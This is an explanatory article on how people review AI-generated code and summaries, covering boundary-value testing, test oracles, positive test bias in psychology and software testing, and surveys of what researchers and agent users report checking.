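# How human reviewers check AI-generated output and whether they test edge cases

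## What a check can and cannot show

Human review of AI-generated output means deciding whether something an AI system produced, such as a program, a data analysis or a summary, is correct enough to use. The reviewer is whoever makes that decision, whether or not reviewing is their job. An engineer who approves changes to a bank's software is a reviewer, and so is an office manager who asked a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula. Some of the output comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and return finished work with little step-by-step direction, so the reviewer may see only the result.

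The reviewer judges the output against a specification, which is what the output is supposed to do or say, whether written down or only in the requester's mind. Much of the vocabulary for this comes from software testing. *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the syllabus for the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB)'s entry-level certificate for testers, separates a defect, which is a flaw in the work itself, from a failure, which is the wrong behaviour that follows when a program runs the flawed part. Some defects cause a failure every time, others do so only in particular circumstances, and a few never do.

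### A delivery charge with one character missing

Suppose an online shop wants free delivery on orders of 50 pounds or more, and a charge of 4 pounds on anything smaller. Someone asks an AI system for the code and gets this:

```
def delivery_charge(order_total):
    if order_total > 50:
        return 0
    return 4
```

The code uses `>` ("more than") where the shop needed `>=` ("at least"), so a customer who spends exactly 50 pounds pays 4 pounds too much. A customer who spends 20 pounds pays the delivery charge and one who spends 80 does not, as intended. Only one of the 10,000 possible totals from a penny to 100 pounds gives the wrong answer, so a few orders picked at random will almost certainly miss it. Customers who add items to get free delivery are aiming for that total.

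Orders of 20 and 80 are typical inputs, the ordinary cases that the task description brings to mind. An order of 50 is an edge case, meaning an input at or beyond a boundary, or an unusual combination, where a program is more likely to fail. A 55-pound basket with a 10-pound voucher is another. The shop's one-line rule doesn't settle that case, because nobody has decided whether it applies to the total before or after the discount.

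Picking 20 and 80 is not careless. A standard technique in the ISTQB syllabus divides the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and tests one member of each, on the theory that any member would expose the same defects as the rest. The delivery rule has two groups, below 50 and from 50 upwards, and 20 and 80 cover both. The theory breaks down because the faulty program draws the line in a slightly different place from the specification: it treats 50.00 as a small order. Testers therefore add the values on either side of each line, here 49.99 and 50.00. Hamburg and Roman (2025), in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, work through every comparison sign a programmer might wrongly pick for a rule about the length of a login name. The same exercise for the delivery rule comes out like this:

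| Condition for free delivery | 20.00 | 49.99 | 50.00 | 80.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 50 (the specification) | right | right | right | right |
| more than 50 (the generated code) | right | right | **wrong** | right |
| exactly 50 | right | right | right | **wrong** |
| at most 50 | **wrong** | **wrong** | right | **wrong** |
| less than 50 | **wrong** | **wrong** | **wrong** | **wrong** |
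| anything except 50 | **wrong** | **wrong** | **wrong** | right |

The two ordinary orders expose four of the five wrong conditions, missing only "more than 50", which is the one in the code. The boundary pair also exposes four but misses "exactly 50", which an order of 80 would catch. Typical inputs therefore do find mistakes, often gross ones, and edge cases do not replace them.

Testing values near a boundary does not always reveal that the boundary is in the wrong place. Hamburg and Roman describe a bank that charges 1% of a trade, with a minimum of 1 euro, rounded to the nearest cent. The 1% fee should take over from the minimum at 100 euros, but for trades of 99.99, 100.00, 100.01 and 100.02 euros, both come to 1.00 euro. A program that wrongly switches at 101 euros therefore charges the right fee on all four. A trade of 100.50 euros reveals the mistake, but finding that value takes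 some arithmetic as well as knowing to test near the boundary.

### Six kinds of check

The quickest check is to glance at the output. The reviewer opens the checkout page, sees "Delivery: £4.00" under a £20 basket, and moves on. This would catch a charge of £4,000 or a missing price. In a plausibility check like this, the reviewer judges the output by whether it looks right or runs without error, and never compares it with an independently known answer.

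Running the code once shows only that the program is complete enough to run on that input. A program halts with an error message when the computer meets an instruction that it cannot carry out, such as dividing by zero or opening a file that does not exist. Checking whether 50 is more than 50 is a valid instruction with the answer "no", and the computer has no record of what the shop wanted, so it reports no error. More runs would not help by themselves. *Fuzzing* tools feed a program huge volumes of input and report any crash or hang. They are convenient because they need no specification, but *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) points out that they can miss errors of meaning. Such a tool could try an order of exactly 50 pounds a thousand times, receive the answer 4 each time, and report nothing. *TinyMonOS* (2026), a paper about an operating system that an AI agent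 wrote, says that a check has to state the expected output and compare the actual output with it.

A supplied test suite pairs inputs with the results the program should give, and it usually comes with the task or from the AI system. Its lines are often assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error when a stated condition does not hold. If the delivery suite has one assertion for an order of 20 and one for an order of 80, both pass. The tool that measures how much of the code the tests ran will report 100%, because the order of 80 runs the line that returns 0 and the order of 20 runs the line that returns 4. ISTQB warns that running a faulty line does not expose a defect that depends on the data.

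The mistake in the delivery code is then a silent defect, meaning that the supplied checks still pass. This term and much of the vocabulary for what reviewers do about such defects follow *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Whether a defect is silent depends on the checks as much as on the code. If the checks also asserted that an order of 50 pays nothing, that assertion would fail and the same mistake would be a loud defect.

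It also matters who wrote the expected results. If the AI system produced the suite by reading its own function, it may well have included an order of 50 with an expected charge of 4. That test passes now but will fail once someone corrects the code. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, describe such tests as relying on the existing program to define correct behavior, so they catch later changes but miss existing bugs.

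An oracle is any source of the right answer against which a reviewer can compare an output. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys the many forms an oracle can take, from formal specifications and older versions of the program to a person with informal expectations, who is the last resort. A reviewer could check the delivery rule against the shop's published terms or a quick hand calculation. For a program that forecasts demand or simulates a bridge, the right answer may be very hard to get.

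Oracles also differ in which faults they can reveal. A reviewer might assert that the charge is never negative, which is true, but the faulty code satisfies that assertion. The reviewer might instead compare pairs of runs and require that delivery never cost more for a larger order than for a smaller one. The faulty code passes that too, since it charges 4 for orders of 20 and 50 and nothing for an order of 80. The reviewer could also ask the same AI system to write the function again and compare the two versions, but this check is weak if the model misreads "or more" the same way twice. Mughal and Bilal rank agreement among programs from one model below agreement with an independently developed program. Even the best oracle can't reveal the fault if the reviewer tests the wrong input. For an order of 80, for example, the faulty code's result matches the shop's own terms.

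A targeted test uses an input chosen because a specific requirement might fail on it. For example, a reviewer who knows that people confuse "more than" with "at least" might check a delivery rule that changes at £50 by running an order of exactly £50. If the code charges £4 where the terms promise free delivery, the result is revealing evidence, meaning that it shows the defect to anyone who interprets it correctly. Rerunning the supplied example, or asking the AI system to "check the code" without suggesting what might be wrong, is a generic check because it examines no particular way of failing. A targeted test can also miss the defect. An order of £0 tests a real risk but would not expose this error.

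A check depends on the reviewer interpreting the rule correctly. If delivery is free on orders of at least 50 pounds, a reviewer who remembers the rule as "free delivery over 50" will see a 4-pound charge on a 50-pound order and think it is correct. Hamburg and Roman caution that phrases like "at least" and "more than" are easy to misread. If the specification was never written down, there may be no single correct reading. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes that, in software teams generally, one engineer's or user's idea of the correct result may differ from another's.

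Suppose the reviewer finds the mistake, corrects the sign, and gets the right results for 20, 49.99, 50 and 80. Testing still cannot prove that no defects remain, a principle that goes back to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes some exceptions. When there are few enough possible inputs, someone can test them all, and a computer can easily test 10,000 order totals if it has an oracle for each. Even then, the tests show only that the program matches its specification. If the shop's manager meant 40 pounds and typed 50, the program will pass every test and still charge customers the wrong amount.

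### Finding the defect without running anything

Someone reading the code can find a defect directly, whereas a test produces a failure that somebody then has to trace to its cause. A reader who knows the rule is "50 or more" can spot the mistake in `order_total > 50` in a few seconds without running anything, then fix the operator and approve the change. ISTQB adds that reading can also cover parts of a program that tests rarely execute.

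When a record shows that a reviewer ran no tests, the reviewer may have compared every condition with the rule, or may have skimmed four tidy lines and thought they looked fine. Dissanayake and colleagues likewise caution that a period with little visible interaction may be careful reading, while a busy one may be routine clicking. To learn how well people review, a researcher needs to know whether they caught the mistake as well as how many tests they ran.

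The usual measure of how often reviewers miss errors is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that they accept as correct. If reviewers give 20 verdicts on faulty functions and approve 8 of them, the rate is 40%. The rate excludes correct functions, so a reviewer who rejects everything scores 0%. Assessing reviewers therefore also requires the share of correct outputs that they wrongly reject. Some papers call the false acceptance rate the "false positive rate" because they count "this is correct" as the positive verdict. Programmers often use "false positive" for the opposite mistake, a warning about a bug that doesn't exist.

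### A contract summary with an exception missing

Text has silent defects too. A confidentiality agreement might forbid the recipient to disclose certain information to anybody, then make an exception for the recipient's own employees. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) calls this pattern "negation by exception", in which a contract states a general rule and then reverses it for particular cases, sometimes pages later. An AI system might summarize the agreement as "The recipient may not disclose the information to anyone." That sentence is clear, grammatical and close to the wording of the main clause, but it omits the exception. A company that relies on it may keep the information from employees who need it.

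A reviewer who glances at this summary will find nothing wrong, and there is no program to run. A more diligent reviewer might check each sentence of the summary against the contract. That is a good way to catch invented terms, but here the reviewer would find the general rule, see that it matches, and stop looking. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) explain in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no words in the summary to inspect. To find it, the reviewer has to go through the contract and check whether each condition and exception appears in the summary.

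A reviewer can apply a targeted test to a summary by asking a question chosen because the summary might get it wrong. Asking whether the recipient may show the information to an employee is like testing an order of 50 pounds. It exposes an error, because the contract allows this and the summary rules it out. Asking whether the recipient may publish the information would miss the error, as an order of 80 pounds would, because the contract and the summary give the same answer.

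Checking a contract summary differs from checking code in two awkward ways. First, the reviewer already has the oracle, which is the contract itself, but consulting it in full means doing the reading that the summary was supposed to save. Second, a summary has to leave things out. Whether a missing exception counts as a defect depends on what the reader needs the summary for, which the request may not have stated. A tenant and a landlord could reasonably want different clauses from the same lease.

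## Why reviewers may favour typical inputs

A reviewer can test a delivery order of exactly 50 pounds as quickly as one of 80, so it isn't obvious why they would test only the 80. One possible explanation, well studied in psychology, is the positive test strategy, in which people who hold a hypothesis tend to examine cases where they expect it to be true. Other explanations depend less on habits of reasoning. Checking takes time, people have little reason to check a system that is usually right, and its remaining mistakes may be hard to see.

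### The 2-4-6 task

The classic demonstration is a number puzzle in Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students wrote down sets of three numbers, with their reasons, and the experimenter said whether each set fitted. They kept a written record, had no time limit, and were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

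A typical first guess was "numbers going up by two". A student who believed this might try 8, 10, 12 and be told that it fits. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so every set that goes up by two fits it, and the student could keep testing such sets indefinitely without discovering the mistake. A useful test would be 2, 4, 7, which breaks the student's rule but fits the real one.

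Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong one and one never announced anything. The six had tried an average of 8.0 sets before announcing, against 3.68 for the 22. For each set that agreed with the reasons they had written down, the six had tried about 1.8 that did not, against about 0.24 for the 22. After the experimenter rejected a rule, the student's next set still fitted that rule just over half the time.

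A reviewer who has seen the delivery code handle orders of 60, 70 and 80 correctly is in much the same position as a student with three favourable answers. But unlike most tasks, Wason's puzzle was designed so that confirming evidence would almost certainly mislead.

### The case for positive tests

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that psychologists had confused two meanings of "seeking disconfirmation". One is examining cases that the hypothesis says will lack some property, and the other is examining the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. In Wason's puzzle these are the same cases, because only a set that doesn't fit the student's rule could refute it. In other tasks they can be quite different.

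Their example is a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to advertise a product. If in fact any visual medium works, more television commercials will never reveal the mistake, and the manufacturer has to try a magazine. If only prime-time television works, a magazine advertisement will fail as expected, so the manufacturer has to find a television commercial that fails.

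Which kind of test is the better bet depends on how common the property is. Suppose a hypothesis picks out a share h of all cases as having the property. Call the chance that one of those positive predictions is wrong z₊, and the chance that a negative prediction is wrong z₋. If the hypothesis is about the right size, meaning that the true share is also h, then it wrongly includes as many cases as it wrongly leaves out:

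h × z₊ = (1 − h) × z₋, so z₊ / z₋ = (1 − h) / h

If a disease affects 1% of people and a hypothesis about who has it picks out the same number, checking someone the hypothesis includes is 99 times as likely to reveal an error as checking someone it excludes. There are as many wrong inclusions as wrong exclusions, but the wrong inclusions are in a much smaller group. Klayman and Ha think most real hypotheses concern minorities like this, which would make positive testing (checking the cases a hypothesis includes) a sensible default. The advantage disappears when half of all cases have the property and reverses when more than half do.

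The positive test strategy alone doesn't predict that reviewers will skip the boundary in the delivery code. The reviewer expects free delivery for orders of 50 pounds or more, but the code grants it only above 50. Because the only error is at exactly 50, only a positive test, which tries an order the reviewer expects to get free delivery, can find it. But an order of 80 is also a positive test, and it would miss the error. Predicting that reviewers will skip the boundary also requires assuming that people pick the first positive case that comes to mind, and 80 is a more natural example of "a big enough order" than 50.

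The strategy gives firmer grounds for expecting reviewers to miss wrong behaviour outside the cases they have in mind. If the code gave free delivery from 40 pounds instead of 50, testing orders of 50 pounds or more would not reveal the error. Checking that "the program does what the description says" also gives reviewers no idea what to try in cases the description doesn't cover, such as the shop's discount voucher.

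The way a task is framed can help people get past the habit. Klayman and Ha describe a version of the number puzzle in which the experimenter labelled each set "DAX" or "MED" instead of saying yes or no. Participants did much better, even though they made fewer negative tests than usual. They treated MED as a separate rule and tried sets that they expected to be MED. A reviewer could similarly start from a hypothesis about how the output fails. Someone who suspects that "this code gets the exact limit wrong" will try an order of 50 first, because they expect the code to fail there.

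Wason's students were testing their own hypotheses, whereas a reviewer is judging something an AI system produced. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), students looked for disconfirming evidence when they only had to assess hypotheses, but not when they also had to come up with them. If that holds for software, reviewers should test AI-written code more severely than their own. The difference may be smaller for someone who wrote a detailed prompt and already thinks of the solution as theirs.

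### Software testers and the specification

*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) describes two experiments that looked for the same habit in software testing. Participants with different levels of expertise tested what a program did, and they tended to test only what the specification said the software should do. More expertise and a more complete specification reduced this tendency, but only partly.

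In *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals*, a review first published in 1993, Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues (2005) reported that tests designed to show that the program works outnumbered tests that challenged it by about four to one. Skilled computer scientists who had no specification made one up, tested against it, and showed the same bias.

Two further studies examined what changes the ratio. Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, varied the testers' expertise, the completeness of the specification and whether the program contained errors. The fullest specifications described how the program should handle both valid and invalid input. The bias appeared in every condition, though it shrank somewhat with expertise and fuller specifications. The effect of errors is less clear. The bias was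 sometimes stronger when the program contained errors, but the earlier review had listed the presence or absence of errors among the factors that may reduce it. In the second study, testers talked aloud as they worked, and their hypotheses came largely from the specification.

That last finding makes the specification's wording important. A tester working through "Free delivery on orders of 50 pounds or more" might well try an order of exactly 50 pounds, because the sentence includes that figure. It doesn't mention vouchers, so the tester may not think to try one.

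A ratio of four to one doesn't by itself show that people run too few challenging tests. If nearly all the defects were in ordinary behaviour, the ratio might even be too low. In *Effects of Negative Testing on TDD*, Causevic, Shukla and colleagues (2013) measured how many defects each kind of test found. Volunteers at Infosys, an Indian software company, wrote programs and tests under one of three procedures. Negative tests, which went beyond the stated requirements, made up 29% of all the tests and revealed 71% of the defects found. On average, a negative test revealed about six times as many defects as a test of the stated requirements.

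The six-to-one figure may be more relevant to reviewing than to testing in general. Developers who write tests alongside their code usually fix the defects that ordinary tests find before they hand the work over, so the remaining defects are disproportionately ones that those tests miss. Reviewers often receive AI-generated code in the same condition, after it has passed the ordinary tests.

Time pressure seems to strengthen testers' preference for checking what the specification states. In *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023) combined an experiment at the University of Oulu in Finland with three replications. They counted a test as consistent if it checked something stated in the specification, and inconsistent if it checked something the specification left out. The Oulu experiment gave students either 30 or 60 minutes to design tests and detected no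 effect of the shorter limit. In the combined results, testers favoured consistent tests and time pressure significantly increased this bias, though results differed between sites.

Having an AI system choose the tests may not avoid the problem. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that ChatGPT-4.0 also favoured tests consistent with the specification. That model is now several generations old, and the result may not hold for newer ones.

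### What three passed tests are worth

How much a preference for typical inputs matters depends on how many inputs expose the defect. If a share p of them does, and someone picks k inputs independently and at random, the chance that at least one exposes it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each of k independent random inputs has probability p of a hit, all k miss with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

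| Share of inputs that expose the defect | Chance that three random tests find it | Tests needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 2 |
| 10% | 27% | 7 |
| 1% | 3% | 69 |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 6,932 |

The bottom row shows the delivery code, which gives the wrong charge for one total in 10,000. A few quick runs catch mistakes that affect many inputs more often than not, but they almost never catch mistakes that affect very few.

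Reviewers don't pick orders at random. A targeted test finds the defect at once, while a reviewer who tries orders of 20, 60 and 80 does slightly worse than the formula suggests, because none of those orders could expose the defect.

A passed test should raise confidence only to the extent that a faulty program would have failed it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. Let d be the chance of a defect before testing and s the chance that any one test would expose the defect if it is there. Assume also that correct code always passes. After k passed tests, the chance of a defect is

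d(1 − s)^k / [d(1 − s)^k + (1 − d)]

Suppose that d is 20% and that each test has a 30% chance of exposing the defect, independently of the others. A faulty program then passes three tests in a row with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. The formula gives 0.0686 / 0.8686, so three passes lower the probability of a defect from 20% to about 8%. With s at 1%, they lower it only to 19.5%. If none of the tests can expose the defect, s is zero and the probability stays at 20%, however many the reviewer runs.

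Passing a single test that would expose the defect 80% of the time lowers the chance of a defect from 20% to under 5%, more than the three weaker tests do together. Reviewers can see that a test passed, but they have to guess how likely it was to expose the defect. Three passes look the same on the screen whether they should lower the chance of a defect to 8% or leave it at 20%.

### When a check is worth its cost

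Shallow checking can also be a sensible economy. A check is worth making when the chance that it reveals a defect, multiplied by the loss that this would avoid, exceeds what the check costs. In the same notation, with L for the loss and c for the cost, that means

d × s × L > c

Suppose a mistake in the delivery code would cost the shop 200 pounds in refunds and complaints, and each test takes 5 pounds' worth of someone's time. With d at 20% and s at 30%, the first test has a 6% chance of revealing a defect, so it is worth 12 pounds. Each passed test lowers d, which makes the next test worth less. The third is worth about 6.50 pounds and the fourth about 4.70, so a reviewer who weighs each test's value against its cost stops after the third.

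This reviewer has acted reasonably if s really is 30%. But if the tests were all orders like 80, s was zero, and none of them was worth even the first 5 pounds. The reviewer still stops at the same point, believing the risk is 8% when it is still 20%. The stopping rule is sound, but it depends on an estimate of s that nobody has checked.

The effort involved can explain which inputs reviewers choose as well as how many tests they run. An edge case is as easy to run as any other input, but it is harder to think of, and the right answer is harder to find. Everyone can see what a customer should pay for an order of 80, but a reviewer may have to ask the shop's manager about an order with a voucher. In Hamburg and Roman's bank-fee example, finding the revealing trade took some arithmetic.

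Some tests are hard to justify because running them means making real decisions. Klayman and Ha give the case of a university admissions panel, which can easily see how its admitted students turn out. To learn whether it is rejecting good applicants, it would have to admit some that it expects to do badly. An office manager who checks a spreadsheet formula only by using it has a similar problem, because real work supplies plenty of ordinary cases, but deliberately entering odd ones in the live accounts would be a bad idea.

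The loss in the formula should include everyone's losses, but reviewers may count only their own. If a mistake harms customers while the reviewer does the work of checking for it, the reviewer will check less than is best for the shop.

If reviewers favour typical inputs to save effort, they should test more edge cases when the stakes rise or when someone gives them the inputs and the right answers. If they instead follow the positive test strategy, habitually looking where they expect success, higher stakes might only lead them to test more typical inputs.

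### After a long run of correct answers

A reviewer who has accepted dozens of good outputs will probably look less closely at the next one. The cost calculation partly explains this. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, someone who starts with no idea how reliable a system is, and then sees n correct outputs in a row, should estimate a 1 / (n + 2) chance that the next is wrong. That chance is 10% after 8 correct outputs and 1% after 98. At 1%, the test that costs 5 pounds in the delivery example is worth 60 pence.

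Reviewers can overcount a system's successes because outputs with defects they don't notice look correct. Checking less closely therefore makes the system's record look better, which makes light checking seem more justified. A run of good answers on routine tasks is also weak evidence of how the system will handle an unusual one.

When faults are rare, people may be less able to notice them as well as less willing to look. In visual search tasks such as baggage screening, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. If the effect extends to review, someone who reads the hundredth output as carefully as the first would still be more likely to overlook a `>` that should be `>=` when faults are rare. The effect applies less to a targeted test, because an order of 50 returns a charge of 4 pounds however rare defects are, and the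 reviewer only has to notice that the number is wrong.

Reviewers can miss a larger share of faulty outputs yet accept fewer of them if faults are rarer. If 20 outputs in 100 are faulty and reviewers miss a tenth of them, they accept 2 faulty outputs per 100. If 1 in 100 is faulty and they miss half, they accept 0.5 per 100. The danger is greatest when a rare mistake is also serious. These ideas come from research on people who monitor machines or search images, and whether they apply to AI-generated code needs to be tested. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, detection fell after a single correct task, a much shorter run than those usually discussed in theories of complacency.

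### Code that looks right

The remaining explanation concerns the code more than the reviewer. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis argues that people make mistakes for many reasons, including slips, overload and ambiguous instructions, and that a reviewer who thinks differently from the author can often spot those mistakes. A language model, however, builds its answer from likely continuations, so even its faulty code looks plausible.

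Spinellis adds that AI assistance removes a safeguard. Programmers who don't understand unfamiliar code generally can't change it successfully, so they discover the gap in their understanding. A reviewer can approve a finished AI-generated change that has passed its automatic tests without noticing that they don't understand it. People also tend to overestimate how well they can explain a mechanism, even one as familiar as a can opener. And they tend to trust automated systems too much, which is known as automation bias. This leads them to accept wrong suggestions and overlook omissions, such as a missing test.

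Tidy code may be part of the reason reviewers fall back on typical inputs. An odd variable name or a tangled condition can make a reviewer wonder what happens there and test it. Short, tidy code raises no such question, so the reviewer tries an ordinary input.

Spinellis offers an argument but no measurements, and the delivery example leaves it open to challenge. A human programmer who confuses "more than" with "at least" writes the same `>`, and it looks just as good. For the argument to hold, either AI systems must produce a larger proportion of such clean-looking mistakes than people do, or reviewers must trust AI-generated code more because of its source. An experiment could test these possibilities separately by giving reviewers identical faulty code labelled as human-written or AI-generated, and then comparing typical human and AI mistakes without labels.

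In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 students and professionals work on their own projects for an hour each. They judged 48.8% of all 2,013 actions to be biased, and 56.4% of the actions that involved a language model. The most common categories of bias in the latter were "Instant Gratification" and "Suggester Preference", which is consistent with reviewers wanting to move on and being inclined to trust the source. But the labels depend on the researchers' interpretation of what developers did and said, and an action can count as biased without letting a defect through.

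## What reviewers say they check

Researchers have surveyed more than a thousand people who program with AI tools. The answers give a fair picture of the kinds of checks people remember making, but much less information about which inputs they tried, including whether they went beyond typical ones, because hardly any researchers asked about this.

### One task each from 527 researchers

The fullest answers come from scientists. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts that researchers who write code gave in the summer of 2025. Each respondent described one recent task they had used an AI tool for, then answered the question "How did you determine if the output of the generative AI tool was acceptable?" Nearly all worked in the United States, about 40% were student research assistants, and the median respondent had six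 years of programming experience. Most used ChatGPT, and few had an agent that could run and repair its own code.

The team sorted the free-text accounts into twelve strategies, and one account could count towards several. The shares below are of the 506 accounts clear enough to classify.

| What the account mentions | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% |
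| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a plot or other visual result | 16.2% |
| Domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulting documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Comparing with a known or earlier result | 7.5% |
| Unit tests or a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asking the AI tool to explain | 2.8% |
| Asking a colleague | 2.0% |
| Working the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
| Asking a different AI tool | 0.4% |

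Running the code is by far the check that reviewers report most often. O'Brien and colleagues defined it as starting the program and seeing that it produces no errors, which on its own is a plausibility check. They acknowledge that it was often unclear from the accounts whether the person had also compared the result with a known answer.

They argue that the useful distinction is whether a check uses evidence from outside the exchange between the person and the AI tool. Such evidence includes references, known results, colleagues and hand calculations. These are mentioned 99 times in total, so at most a fifth of the accounts include any of them.

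Some of the informal checks were good. One respondent made two small data files whose correct results were easy to work out, and ran the code on them. Another used a small dataset with a known regression result, so both had an oracle to compare the output against.

How much people checked depended on the task. Running the code was the only check mentioned in 31 of the 88 debugging accounts, but in just 7 of the 59 about mathematical or scientific computing. Someone who pastes an error message into ChatGPT can easily see whether the message has gone away, but it can also go away because the fix changed something it shouldn't have. For plots, 56 of 100 accounts mentioned looking at the picture. That is enough to check a change of colour, but it may not reveal that the code dropped half the data before drawing anything.

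Programmers' experience made no detectable difference to which strategies they reported or how many.

### What "I tested it" means

Respondents often wrote that they had "tested" the code. A software engineer might mean that they ran a saved suite of automated checks, while a scientist may only mean that they ran the program. O'Brien and colleagues counted phrases like "I tested it" as running the code, and used the test-suite category only when a respondent explicitly mentioned unit tests (automated checks of small pieces of a program) or something similar. They chose this rule partly because earlier research had found that test suites were uncommon in scientific software.

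The rule is sensible, but it groups together reviewers who did very different things. Suppose three reviewers check the delivery code from earlier, which wrongly charges for delivery on an order of exactly 50 pounds. One tries an order of 80, another tries 20 and 80, and a third tries 50 because people often get the limit wrong. All three could write "I tested it" and would count as running the code, but only the third could have found the mistake.

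Another of the team's rules makes the 52.8% too low. They credited people only with what they wrote, so a respondent who mentioned looking at the finished plot counted as inspecting a plot but not as running the code, even though the code had to be run to produce the plot.

In the same survey, 28.7% of researchers said they regularly used unit tests in their programming, about ten times the 2.8% who mentioned test suites for this one task. Perhaps researchers seldom think a quick job for ChatGPT is worth a test suite, or perhaps people leave things out when they write a sentence or two about something they did weeks ago.

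### Confidence and the checks behind it

Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in evaluating the tool's output. O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable association between confidence and the checking strategies respondents reported. After they adjusted for programming experience, the five most common strategies together did not significantly improve the prediction of confidence, and neither did the number of strategies. Respondents who mentioned reading the code had an average confidence of 4.27, compared with 4.09 for those who didn't, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

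Two other ratings predicted confidence better, though both correlations are modest: the respondent's confidence in the AI tool (0.33) and their confidence that they could do the task unaided (0.30).

O'Brien and colleagues offer two explanations but say they cannot distinguish between them with their data. People may have made checks that they didn't write down, which would blur any real association, or trust in the tool may partly replace checking. The correlation with unaided skill could also mean that people who know the task well recognise wrong answers quickly and are right to feel confident after a light check. Finding out whether confident reviewers catch more mistakes requires code with known defects, like the code Dissanayake and colleagues used in their experiment.

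### Developers who supervise agents

Developers whose agents edit whole projects are a different population from researchers who use a chat window. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 current users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About three quarters answered as industry developers, interns or freelancers. The team recruited mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a paid survey platform, and discarded nearly two thirds of the 583 submissions, most often because respondents had finished implausibly fast.

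When reviewing an agent's code, 63% of respondents said they compared the output with the requirements, and 56% said they inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes. 53% said they focused on understanding the approach behind the change. Fewer (38%) said they relied on automated tests or continuous integration, which runs a project's checks whenever someone submits a change. Only 21% said they relied on another developer, and 12% on another AI tool.

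That 38% is much higher than the 2.8% of researchers who mentioned a test suite. Commercial software projects are more likely to have tests already, and an agent can run them without being asked. The questions also differed. Wu and colleagues had people choose from a list and asked about the past month or a typical recent one, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked an open-ended question about a single task. It is easier to tick "automated tests" than to think of mentioning them, and people have more occasions to use them in a month than in one task. We can't tell from the two surveys how much of the gap is due to differences in the respondents rather than the questions.

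The most popular option was "Compared output against requirements". A reviewer can honestly choose it without testing an edge case, even though it sounds like the most demanding item on the list. For example, they might read "free delivery on orders of 50 pounds or more", try an order of 80 pounds and see no delivery charge. This questionnaire is unusual in listing edge-case checks as a separate option. The paper doesn't give the share of reviewers who chose that option, and reports only that they were less inclined to approve an agent's destructive or privileged commands without close review.

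Of the respondents, 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and 55% struggled with large changes or changes across several files. Only 2% said that reviewing an agent's code was generally not challenging. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

The 51% figure fits Spinellis's argument about plausible-looking code, though nobody asked the same developers about code from colleagues. It could also understate the problem, because reviewers who never notice such mistakes have no reason to report that they are hard to notice.

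Asked more generally, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Many of them were less careful with permission requests, which agents often make before they run a command or open a file. Of these careful code reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference small enough to be chance.

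### Careful professionals and careless vibe coders

Two reported findings from late 2025 don't quite match the original papers, and they look hard to reconcile. The first is that 69% of professional developers carefully review every change an agent makes, and the second is that 36% of people who code with AI skip quality assurance altogether.

The 69% is nine of the 13 developers observed at work in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025). The study also surveyed 99 other experienced developers, but the survey had no question about how they checked code. The closest question was how often they felt they had to modify it, and the average answer was the middle of the scale. A few respondents volunteered more detail, including one who would "read every line of code before accepting".

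Even in a random sample of 13 professionals, a result of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 42% to 87% (a 95% confidence interval). The 52% in Wu and colleagues' survey is well within that range. These 13 were also not chosen at random. All had at least three years' professional experience, and the researchers found most of them through their own networks. Each spent 45 minutes working and thinking aloud while researchers watched and asked questions, which tends to bring out people's best habits.

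How the 13 participants checked the agent's work also depended on the task. All nine who reviewed every change were working within their own expertise. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent drive the implementation and did not necessarily read its code, but they watched its decisions and the program's behaviour sceptically. The last participant used the agent to explain an unfamiliar codebase and made the changes himself.

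The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in 2025 for describing what you want and accepting the resulting code without really looking at it. For *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025) collected 101 blog posts, news articles and similar sources on the practice and extracted 518 relevant passages. Of the 132 passages about quality assurance, 48 (36%) described skipping it, 29% described manual testing or edits, 18% described uncritical trust, and 10% described handing the checking back to the AI tool.

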